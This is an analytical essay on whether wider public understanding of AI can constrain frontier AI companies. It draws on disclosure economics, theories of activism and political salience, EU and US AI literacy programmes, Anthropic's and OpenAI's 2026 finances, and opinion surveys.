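# Can wider public understanding of AI constrain the decisions of frontier AI companies?

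## What would count as public understanding constraining an AI company

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They decide how their models behave, who may use them, when to release a new one and how quickly to build a stronger one. Most of the people affected have no say in these decisions. Some hope that a public that knows more about AI could act as a check on the companies. Recital 20 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, expresses a version of that hope by linking teaching people about AI to "democratic control" (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, 2024).

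Whether public understanding can constrain AI companies depends on the steps between people learning something and a company changing a decision. Companies change decisions for many reasons, often several at once, so the terms need careful definitions.

### Understanding and its neighbours

Public understanding means accurate knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how their makers decide. It is easily confused with awareness, which means only having heard of AI or knowingly used it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed opinion research, mostly from North America and Europe, and found that awareness and use were rising steadily, though unevenly.

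People can worry a lot about AI while knowing little about it. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that the American and British publics lean towards concern about AI. They also found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic overall, though some of them worry more about particular risks or uses. We should therefore not expect teaching people about AI to make them more worried overall.

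Salience is the weight people give an issue relative to others when they vote, buy or protest. A voter can know a great deal about AI and still choose candidates for their policies on rent. Skill with AI tools is different from both knowledge and salience. A lawyer may draft contracts all day with Claude, Anthropic's model, without knowing who elects Anthropic's board.

Surveys often blur these distinctions. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions, Dreksler and colleagues found that the vast majority concern the "cognitive" side of attitudes, meaning what people think rather than what they feel or do. That category includes opinions as well as knowledge, so a questionnaire can consist almost entirely of cognitive questions without testing what people know.

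Constraint means that public pressure changes what a company decides. In August 2026 Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares, would list public backlash against AI and data centres as a "key risk factor". This shows that Anthropic is paying attention to the backlash, but it would be evidence of constraint only if Anthropic then withheld a model or refused a contract because of it. Even then, it would be evidence that public understanding constrained the company only if knowledge of AI contributed to the backlash.

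### Six steps from a lesson to a decision

The causal chain has six steps. Someone learns something true about AI. This makes them want a company to behave differently. They act on that wish, the action harms the company or believably threatens to, the company changes a decision, and the change lasts.

Public understanding can fail to constrain an AI company at any of several steps. Suppose subscribers learn that a chatbot tends to agree with users who are plainly wrong. They may find this charming, or they may dislike it but keep paying because the tool is useful at work. If thousands cancel, the company may still blame the price. If the company does fix the behaviour, it may return in the next model.

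As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the step before it had, the whole chain would succeed about 12% of the time. So good evidence about one step, such as evidence that a course raises test scores, is weak evidence about the whole chain.

Other causes can also produce the later steps in the chain. A safety incident or a week of bad headlines can prompt people to act even if they have learned very little, and a legal duty can burden a company without any public action. When a company backs down after all of these at once, crediting public understanding is mostly guesswork. More useful evidence comes from experiments, and from natural experiments in which an event or rule gave information to some people or firms but not others.

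Five routes can carry pressure from the public to a company:

- Customers can complain, cancel or take their business to a rival.
- Employees can object from inside, refuse work or leave. They usually know more than outsiders about what the company is doing.
- Voters choose the lawmakers who write the rules, and in some places they vote on measures directly.
- Juries decide whether a company is liable for harm and how much it must pay. A handful of people who follow the technical evidence, or fail to, can settle a large claim.
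- Regulators can demand information, impose fines and sometimes block a product. What matters most here is the officials' own understanding, though the public can influence their mandate and budget.

### What giving way costs

Companies give up some things far more readily than others. The table ranks five kinds of decision, cheapest first.

| Decision | An example of giving way | Main cost to the company |
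|---|---|---|
| Product behaviour | Changing how a chatbot answers users in distress | Engineering time, perhaps some lost use |
| Customer contracts | Turning away a buyer or a type of use | The revenue from that buyer |
| Political spending | Ending donations to an election group | Influence over future law |
| Release dates | Holding back a finished model | Sales that go to rivals in the meantime |
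| Training stronger models | Slowing or stopping the next model | The growth plan, and computing power already on order |

The order is a matter of judgement, and political spending fits it least well. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A company that stops funding one saves money but loses influence, and the value of that influence is hard to estimate.

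The two ends of the ranking are easier to defend, because Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares in November 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile that draws on those filings, puts the revenue lost to the company's price cuts at about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its $33.2 billion revenue over the first nine months of the year, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Turning all of them away would hurt the company, but it would survive comfortably.

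Slowing down would be harder. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, mostly of computing capacity. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of the end of September 2026. Some of that capacity serves existing customers, so not all of it is a bet on stronger models. But Anthropic owes the money either way, and its plan for paying depends on growth.

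In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports from a close reading of the original filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. He says the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Public pressure that changes a chatbot's tone is therefore poor evidence that similar pressure could slow the training of the next model.

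### Who pays, and what outsiders can see

On average, losing one large customer would reduce Anthropic's revenue as much as losing nearly ten thousand small ones. According to Sacra, subscriptions supplied 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage charges supplied 79%. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months accounted for 74% of revenue in that period, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Dividing revenue by the number of customers in each group gives an average of roughly $2.2 million a year for a large customer and $230 for a small one.

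OpenAI's revenue is also shifting from consumers to businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that about 60% of revenue came from consumers in early 2026, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. By August, most of it came from businesses. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) also reported that business customers' share of revenue had passed half in the third quarter.

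Large business customers do switch suppliers, but usually for commercial reasons. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a chief executive who called the risk of firms moving to cheaper models "existential", and Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work to whichever model currently does it best. Developers therefore already face the threat of customers leaving, but business customers rarely leave over how a developer behaves.

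Customers do not cover all the costs, either. In the third quarter OpenAI took in just over $10 billion and made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Investors have to make up the difference. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on $17.0 billion of revenue, by Rijo's figures. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses, so they can more easily ignore unhappy AI customers. Sacra points out that Google also invests in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers of computing power, so someone who drops Gemini for Claude in protest may still be sending Google money.

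Members of the public can buy stock in an AI company and still have little say in its decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Employees receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters.

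Governments buy AI models too, but their greater power is to stop a company from selling to anyone else. Roytburg (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*) presented the US government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a risk for prospective shareholders.

All of this pressure depends on somebody outside the company knowing what it has done. The public can see a chatbot's answers, but not a training run or a developer's internal use of models it has not released. Internal use matters a good deal if the company plans to have AI build better AI, because that work happens before any customer sees a product. Mowshowitz reads the filing as accepting evaluators embedded in Anthropic, which would let a few specialists see some of what happens inside. Even ordinary facts about a private company can be hard to establish. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously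 reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, well below the figure in earlier press reports. If professional investors and reporters can be that wrong about sales, the public has little chance of keeping track of an unannounced model.

### What AI literacy programmes teach

The best-known legal duty to teach people about AI, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, has recently become weaker. The 2024 text required companies that supply or deploy AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) described the final deal as a compromise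 between the Council, which represents member governments and wanted a voluntary scheme, and the European Parliament, which took a stricter position.

Parliament adopted the compromise on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The amended article still binds companies, but only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Germany's regulator confirms that they don't need standardised training, an outside certificate or an AI officer (Bundesnetzagentur, *AI literacy*). The think tank interface objects that the softer wording still leaves companies unsure what literacy means in practice.

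The EU AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons" and awareness of possible harm, but the literacy duty it places on companies covers only staff and people who work with the systems on their behalf. Frontier developers are providers under the Act, so they must support their own employees' literacy, which could in principle make objectors inside the companies better informed. The duty does not require OpenAI, for example, to tell the public how it chooses a release date.

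The United States has taken a voluntary approach aimed at workers. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor issued a framework that defines AI literacy as competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly. Its five content areas are the principles of AI, its uses, directing it, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. In March, the department announced a free text-message course in *US Department of Labor launches ‘Make America AI-Ready’ initiative*. The course takes about ten minutes a day for a week, and Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026) described the intended audience as Americans sceptical of the technology.

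Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues published the lessons with a review in *Make America AI Ready*. They liked the plain explanation of hallucination (a model stating something false with confidence) and the repeated advice to check results. Their main complaint about scope was that a course from the department responsible for workers contained very little about work, largely skipping AI in hiring, monitoring and layoffs. They suggested that a sequel cover these topics and the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

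In one of the quizzes, a coworker submits an AI-written report without reading it, and the report contains an invented statistic. The correct answer to who is responsible is the coworker, and "the company that made the AI" is marked wrong. In another, a friend gets useless results from AI, and the correct explanation is that the prompt was vague. These answers are sensible enough as workplace advice, but as civic education they place responsibility on the user nearly every time.

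These programmes mostly teach people to use AI. They include a useful amount about how it fails and almost nothing about how its makers make decisions. Someone who finishes the American course might be a slightly better juror in a case about a chatbot's false statement, but would be no better at judging whether the company should have released the chatbot. They may well have become the company's customer, since the exercises involve using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok.

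### Why compare AI with food, privacy and climate

Programmes aimed at judging AI companies are too new and too few to have a long record, so some of the evidence has to come from nutrition, privacy and climate campaigns. These campaigns set out to inform the public about harms that buyers could not easily see, in the hope that companies would change. Each has run long enough for researchers to check what companies did afterwards. Dreksler and colleagues recommend climate research as a model because it has tracked both how many people support action and how many others they think support it.

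None of the three cases closely matches AI. Shoppers can compare the grams of salt or sugar printed on two packets, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Privacy campaigns often lead to a setting that users can switch off, but no setting lets users decide whether a company trains a stronger model. Greenhouse gas emissions come from a vast number of sources and build up over decades, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and they can release a new one within months, perhaps before a public campaign about the last one has got going.

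## What economic and political theory predicts

Companies might tell buyers how safe their products are even if nobody campaigns for them to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that under certain conditions a seller does best by telling the whole truth, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this result unravelling. If it held for AI, the public would only need to be suspicious of companies that kept quiet.

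### Why silence can count against a company

In a hypothetical market, three AI companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell models that differ only in how safe they are. Anyone can check a company's safety results once it publishes them. Buyers who knew the results would pay $90 a month for Alder's model, $60 for Birch's and $30 for Cedar's.

If all three companies stay silent, buyers cannot tell the models apart and will pay the average, $60. Alder can get $90 by publishing, so it publishes. Buyers now know that the silent companies are Birch and Cedar, and offer each $45. Birch can get $60 by publishing, so it publishes too. Cedar is then the only silent company, so it gets $30 whether it publishes or not.

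Grossman argues that even a monopolist cannot hide the quality of its product. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples and the seller promises "at least six". A sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheap to own over its lifetime. A wary buyer would wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

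### Where AI safety claims break the argument

Grossman assumes that sellers do not lie, either because the law forbids it or because they guarantee what they say. This is probably the easiest assumption to meet. A developer that made up a test score would risk a lawsuit, though a vague promise of "responsible" AI carries much less risk.

A claim must also take almost no money or effort to check and explain. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which a patient might need years of medical training to judge. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's claim. A score on a named test is closer to the number of oranges, but only if outsiders can run the same test on the same model and know what the score means. Nutrition labels are a fairer test of the theory, since any laboratory can measure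 sugar.

Buyers must also believe that the seller knows the truth. Developers often don't know how a new model will fail, so a company that says nothing about a danger may not have looked for it. Once buyers accept that explanation, they no longer take silence as a sign of danger, and a company can keep the explanation plausible by not testing for the danger.

The assumption most relevant to public education is that buyers notice when information is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist selling to some people who know that a product might have a harmful effect and others who have never considered the possibility. The larger the second group, the less likely the company is to disclose. This is a fairly direct argument for teaching people how AI fails, because customers who have never heard that chatbots can encourage delusions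 will not ask how often they do.

Grossman argues that warranties can reveal quality that nobody can check in advance. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, but everyone can see it break down, so buyers can infer that a maker that refuses a full warranty builds poor cars. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate a business for losses from its model's errors. But it could not credibly promise to cover a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, and a warranty to a customer would not help a stranger whom the customer harmed with the model.

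### When the harm falls on someone else

In Grossman's model, people pay more for quality because they benefit from it themselves. Suppose instead that a firm saves $50,000 a year by choosing the riskier of two AI models. The firm knows that its choice causes $1 million a year in expected harm, but only $100 of that falls on the firm and the rest falls on strangers. Switching to the safer model would cost the firm a net $49,900 a year, so it has no financial reason to switch even though it understands the danger.

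Some buyers would switch to a safer AI product out of concern for strangers. But one buyer's switch barely reduces the total harm, so even a decent person may wait for others to go first. Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* describes voting in similar terms. Shoppers who misjudge a purchase bear the consequences themselves, whereas the consequences of a voter's mistake are spread across everyone, so voters have little reason to get things right. Customers are in much the same position when an AI product mainly endangers other people.

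### Leaving, complaining and campaigning

People who do decide to act can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When people leave, a company loses money but learns little about what went wrong. Complaints explain the problem but are easier to ignore. Loyalty can strengthen voice, because people who are reluctant to leave have more reason to complain, and their eventual departure is a more serious threat.

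Easy exit can even protect a bad company. Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to road transport, and the state covered the railway's losses. Hirschman also observed that rival companies can swap unhappy customers. If a thousand people switch from ChatGPT to Claude and another thousand switch from Claude to ChatGPT, neither developer has fewer customers.

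Activists try to turn the loss of individual customers into a threat to the company. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) uses the term "private politics" for campaigns that try to change a company's practices without relying on new laws or their enforcement. The best targets sell to consumers who can easily switch, and the best issues are simple, morally compelling and attractive to the media.

Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell had all of this. Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure weighing about 14,500 tons, in the North Sea. Activists occupied it with journalists alongside, sales at German Shell stations fell by 20–30%, and Shell gave in within two months of the start of the occupation. The chairman of Shell Germany had cited studies that favoured disposal at sea. Greenpeace's negotiator replied that ordinary people wouldn't follow the technical details but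 knew they would be fined for dumping a can in a lake. The campaign changed Shell's decision without depending on motorists to understand marine disposal.

Boycotts can still fail when customers can switch easily. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it directed 15% of its bank deposits, purchases and wholesale business to black-owned firms. The company publicised its existing record on minority employment, its chairman refused to meet Jackson for months, and Jackson eventually backed down. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail. Counting failures may still understate the influence of boycotts, because companies can change their practices early to avoid becoming targets, much as legislators amend a bill they expect the president to veto.

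Frontier developers are becoming harder for activists to target as more of their revenue comes from businesses. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how activists in other industries targeted a firm's suppliers and distributors when the firm itself was too hard to attack or had little to fear from a direct campaign. Activists might similarly picket a bank that uses a developer's AI model, since the bank could lose depositors.

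A reputation for responsibility can also make a company more vulnerable to campaigners. Baron describes how BP presented itself as the environmentally serious oil company, and how campaigners held it to that image when it sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge. BP later left the group lobbying to open the refuge. By the same logic, Anthropic's reputation for safety should make it easier to embarrass than a rival that promises less.

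### Quiet politics

Public opinion can also influence companies through government, if politicians think voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and concluded in the closing chapter that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few voters cared about the subject, managers usually got the rules they wanted, mainly through skilled lobbying and the deference of legislators. Campaign donations mattered less.

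American lobbying provides similar evidence. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion supported its position.

However, an issue can be salient without being well understood. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes populism as "high-volume, low-content noisy politics" that weakens business by attacking the experts and elite networks through which companies get their way. A public that distrusts AI companies without knowing much about them could therefore still reduce their influence. But the details of any resulting law go back to committees, where few voters follow the argument and industry experts regain their advantage.

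A company's users can also make it harder to constrain. Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that politicians hesitate to regulate companies such as Amazon and Google because so many people rely on them daily. Users' support for these companies weakens when an issue, such as Facebook's handling of personal data, makes people think as citizens instead of consumers. If chatbots work the same way, courses that teach people to use AI without explaining how AI companies behave could increase support for those companies.

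Scandals can quickly make an issue salient. In Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), an interview about his book with Taeku Lee, Culpepper argued that scandals mostly activate views people already hold, and that they give reformers who have spent years on a proposal a chance to get it passed. On this account, reformers need to understand the subject in detail, but the public mainly needs to be angry at the right time. The Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* notes that scandals have not consistently led to new policy, particularly in the United States.

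### Does ignorance cancel out?

Voters may make a sensible collective decision about AI even if most of them know little about it. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in 1992 that individual errors tend to cancel out when pollsters combine many people's opinions. Caplan, who criticizes this argument, illustrates it with an electorate in which 99% of people vote at random. The random votes split about evenly between two candidates, so the informed 1% decide the winner.

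If 10,000 voters in an electorate of a million understand an AI bill and favour candidate A by 60% to 40%, they give A a lead of 2,000 votes. If the other 990,000 choose by coin toss, the gap between their votes for the two candidates will typically be about 1,000 (the square root of 990,000), so A wins about 98% of the time. In a town of 10,000 voters with the same proportions, the informed voters give A a lead of only 20, while the gap among the others is typically about 100, so A wins only about 58% of the time.

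This depends on uninformed voters being equally likely to vote for either side. If those in the large electorate lean towards B by just 50.1% to 49.9%, they cancel the informed voters' lead.

Opinion surveys suggest that people's errors on a given issue lean in one direction. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 to estimate what the public would want if everyone were equally well informed. The estimates were more progressive than actual opinion on some issues and more conservative on others. Part of the reason is that some social groups know more about politics than others. Althaus argues in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that polls can therefore give some groups' views disproportionate weight.

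According to *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, the political scientist Robert Erikson was unconvinced by these estimates, noting that the simulated informed public opposed government services yet was more willing to be taxed. People who know more about politics may also differ from others in ways that a survey does not measure, so teaching everyone else would not necessarily give them the same views.

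Caplan goes further and argues that voters make severe, systematic errors about economics. They underrate markets and trade with foreigners, value jobs over output, and think the economy is doing worse than it is. If Caplan is right, some public hostility to AI companies, particularly over job losses, comes from these errors, and better education would reduce the pressure on the companies. People could also make mistakes about AI that favor the companies, since many learn about it from the companies' own marketing. We can't tell from theory which bias is larger.

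### A few informed watchers

Most people will never read a safety evaluation, but they may not need to if somebody they trust does. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators inspect an agency's work themselves. With "fire alarms", they rely on citizens and interest groups to complain when something goes wrong. The second method takes legislators much less time and effort, and the prospect of a complaint can deter misconduct.

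*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) applies the idea to elections. An inattentive voter can influence a legislator who fears that a rival candidate will expose an unpopular vote. For AI, the watchers might be employees, journalists or outside evaluators, and a few hundred of them could in principle keep watch for millions of people.

However, what watchers report depends on their motives. Cameron and Gordon point out that students complain about undeserved low grades but never about undeserved high ones. Chatbot users have similar incentives. A user will complain if a model refuses a harmless question, but someone who wanted dangerous instructions and got them will keep quiet. A developer that relied on user complaints would hear far too much about excessive caution compared with dangerous answers.

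People stop listening to watchers who raise the alarm too often, and a company can dismiss even a justified warning as fake if the public cannot easily check it. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* therefore stresses trusted media and fact-checking. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* adds that regulators make biased and inconsistent decisions when the signals reaching the politicians who oversee them are too crude for a complex subject. "Whistleblower says model is dangerous" is a very crude signal. The public needs some basis for telling a serious warning from a publicity stunt, though it doesn't need to know how to test a model.

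Visibility can also encourage empty gestures. Cameron and Gordon discuss models in which voters see what politicians do long before they see the results, so politicians choose popular measures that they know may fail. AI companies could similarly announce a safety board, which everyone can see, without changing an internal training run.

### When a company should give way

A company that cares only about money should give way when holding out would cost more than it gains:

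**N × m × T + H + L + P > G**

N is the number of customers the company would lose by holding out, m is the monthly margin on each (what they pay minus what it costs to serve them), and T is the number of months they would stay away. H is the extra cost of hiring and keeping staff, L is the expected legal cost, and P is the expected cost of political consequences, such as stricter regulation. G is what the company gains by holding out.

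Suppose a dispute would drive away 100,000 customers, each worth $10 a month in margin, for six months. That would cost the company $6 million. With another $2 million for hiring, $5 million for legal risk and $2 million for political trouble, the dispute would cost $15 million. The company should therefore agree if critics want a change to a chatbot's behaviour that would cost $4 million, but refuse if they want it to delay a model and the delay would cost $200 million.

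The left side includes only losses that the company could avoid by conceding, so customers who have left for good don't count. G is higher if some customers would dislike the concession or if one concession might encourage further demands. The margin can be negative, in which case the company saves money when a user leaves, at least in the short run. Managers act on what they expect, so a believable threat can work before anyone cancels.

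Competition affects both sides of the condition. It gives customers alternatives, which raises N and helps people who want a chatbot to behave differently, but it also makes delay much more expensive. Suppose a company postpones a new model for three months. If it has no rivals, most of its customers will wait, so it might lose $100 million. If a rival releases on time, the company may also lose customers worth $50 million a month for two years, which adds $1.2 billion.

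The cost rises again if managers think they are racing towards a lasting lead. Suppose they value that lead at $500 billion and believe a three-month delay would reduce their chance of winning it by one percentage point. By their estimate, the delay now costs another $5 billion. Even if they are wrong about the race, this belief is enough to make them resist a boycott that would have worked on a company without rivals.

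Pressure on every developer at once lowers the cost of delay. If the rival has to wait as well, customers have nowhere better to go and neither company falls behind, so the cost drops back towards $100 million. A boycott of one company can only raise the cost of refusing to delay, whereas a rule that binds all of them also reduces the gain from refusing. Voters and regulators therefore have an advantage over customers in influencing decisions about release dates or training. Such a rule also fits Anthropic's stated preference for an industry-wide slowdown, although a company can safely endorse one while it has little chance of passing.

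## Surveys of what people know about AI and what they want

Surveys can measure what people know about AI and how they want its makers to behave, which are the first two steps of the causal chain. Knowledge is harder to measure than opinion because it requires a test with right and wrong answers. Many researchers have instead asked people how much they think they know.

### Tested and self-rated knowledge

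People who use a chatbot every day may feel well informed without knowing how it produces an answer. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) criticised earlier scales for measuring this kind of confidence and used two multiple-choice tests instead.

For the first test, the researchers drew up 47 questions from research and teaching materials, then cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. The test covers where AI is used, how it works, good practice and regulation. For the second, they took a published list of 17 things an AI-literate person should understand, had Claude and ChatGPT each write a question on every item, and chose one of the two questions for each.

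The median score on the 25-question test was 13 among 1,006 American adults, a sample that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Undergraduates scored 18, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as surveys, scored 19. On the 17-question test, the median was 13 in two samples of online survey workers and 10 in a market research firm's consumer panel. Studies that recruit online survey workers therefore probably overstate what the public knows.

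Judging by their topics, neither test covers how AI companies make decisions, so someone could get full marks without knowing who decides when OpenAI releases a model.

"Don't know" answers give a rough idea of how sure people feel. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, a third of US adults were unsure whether AI was more likely to help or harm them, compared with 9% of AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* reported that 16% of registered voters had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% for each of six other issues.

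### People who know less are often keener to use AI

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully and colleagues asked four groups, and 64–74% of each predicted this. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

The seven studies mostly found the opposite. "Receptivity" here means how inclined people are to use AI. The last column gives the share of the differences in receptivity that knowledge accounts for, calculated from the published test statistics.

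| Study | Participants | Measure of knowledge | Measure of receptivity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity | Agreement with four statements about AI | 36% |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | 25-question test | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | 17-question test | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | 8% |
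| 4 | 1,006 US adults, matched to the population | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 online workers | 17-question test | The four statements from Study 1 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | 25-question test | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 consumer panel members | 17-question test | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | Direction varied by task |

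The comparison between countries has the largest figure but is the least convincing. It combines an index of each country's AI talent with a 2021 survey of 19,504 adults by the polling firm Ipsos. Agreement with the four statements was typically about six percentage points lower in a country with twice another's talent score. Adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy shrank the difference without removing it. But the index counts things like AI job titles, so it reflects a country's AI workforce more than what an ordinary resident knows. Someone who dreads AI could also agree with one of the statements, that AI would "profoundly change my daily life", though the result held for each statement separately.

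The studies of individuals are better evidence, but the effects are modest. In the matched American sample, people who answered ten more questions correctly scored about one point lower on a seven-point scale of preference for AI. In Study 3, people who scored lower on AI knowledge reported using AI tools more often, even after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and enthusiasm for technology. In Study 5, which asked about AI products in general, knowledge made almost no difference. The same three researchers ran all the studies, so the studies aren't independent replications.

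The researchers think people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems more magical to them. Someone who thinks judging a joke requires a sense of humour may feel awe when a machine does it. They measured this sense of magic by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the matched sample, it accounted for roughly 10–30% of the link between low knowledge and receptivity. But agreeing with some of the statements comes close to admitting ignorance, so we would expect low scorers to agree with them even if AI didn't seem magical to them.

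Studies 6 and 7 tested the explanation better by varying the tasks. In Study 6, the gap between low and high scorers narrowed on tasks that people considered objective. In Study 7, low scorers were keener on AI in a group that judged tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial. High scorers were keener in a second group, which judged related tasks that seem to need those qualities less, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Knowledge seems to change which tasks people would give to AI, without making them warier of it in general.

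Low scorers were also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity and rated AI as less ethical. If teaching low scorers about AI gave them the attitudes of high scorers, they might buy fewer AI products for creative or personal tasks, but they might also feel less need for politicians to restrain the companies.

Neither effect is certain, because the researchers measured knowledge without changing it. People who score well may differ in other ways that explain their preferences. Using AI could also affect what people know about it, although the researchers point out that experience should raise scores, which would have worked against their result. Experiments that teach some people about AI and not others would be a better test of both effects.

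### Experts are more hopeful but still want rules

In Pew's surveys from summer and autumn 2024, AI experts were much less worried about AI than the public overall. If learning about AI made people want to restrain it, we might expect experts to be the most worried.

| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
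| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, many earn a living from it, and they have more reason to expect to benefit. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of the experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. That 21-point gap is much larger than the four-point gap between experts and the public. Experts' trust in companies may therefore depend more on where they work than on their expertise, although people who distrust companies may prefer to work at universities.

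Although the experts were more optimistic, they were like the public in being more likely to worry that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The two groups were equally worried about bias (55% each). A public that thought more like the experts might put more pressure on companies over false information and less over jobs. Expert opinion may have changed since 2024. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of frontier developers are now calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

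### What Americans want from AI companies

A large majority of Americans support stricter rules for AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,202 adults, in which 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none.

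Quinnipiac also offered respondents four options for how quickly American companies should develop AI. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same week, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought so, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

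77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, but 64% thought AI was moving too fast. The difference may come from the wording, since the option to stop mentioned safety and might have appealed to people who didn't object to the pace. Dreksler and colleagues warn that small changes in terminology can produce very different answers to questions about AI. Both polls still found a clear majority worried about the speed of development.

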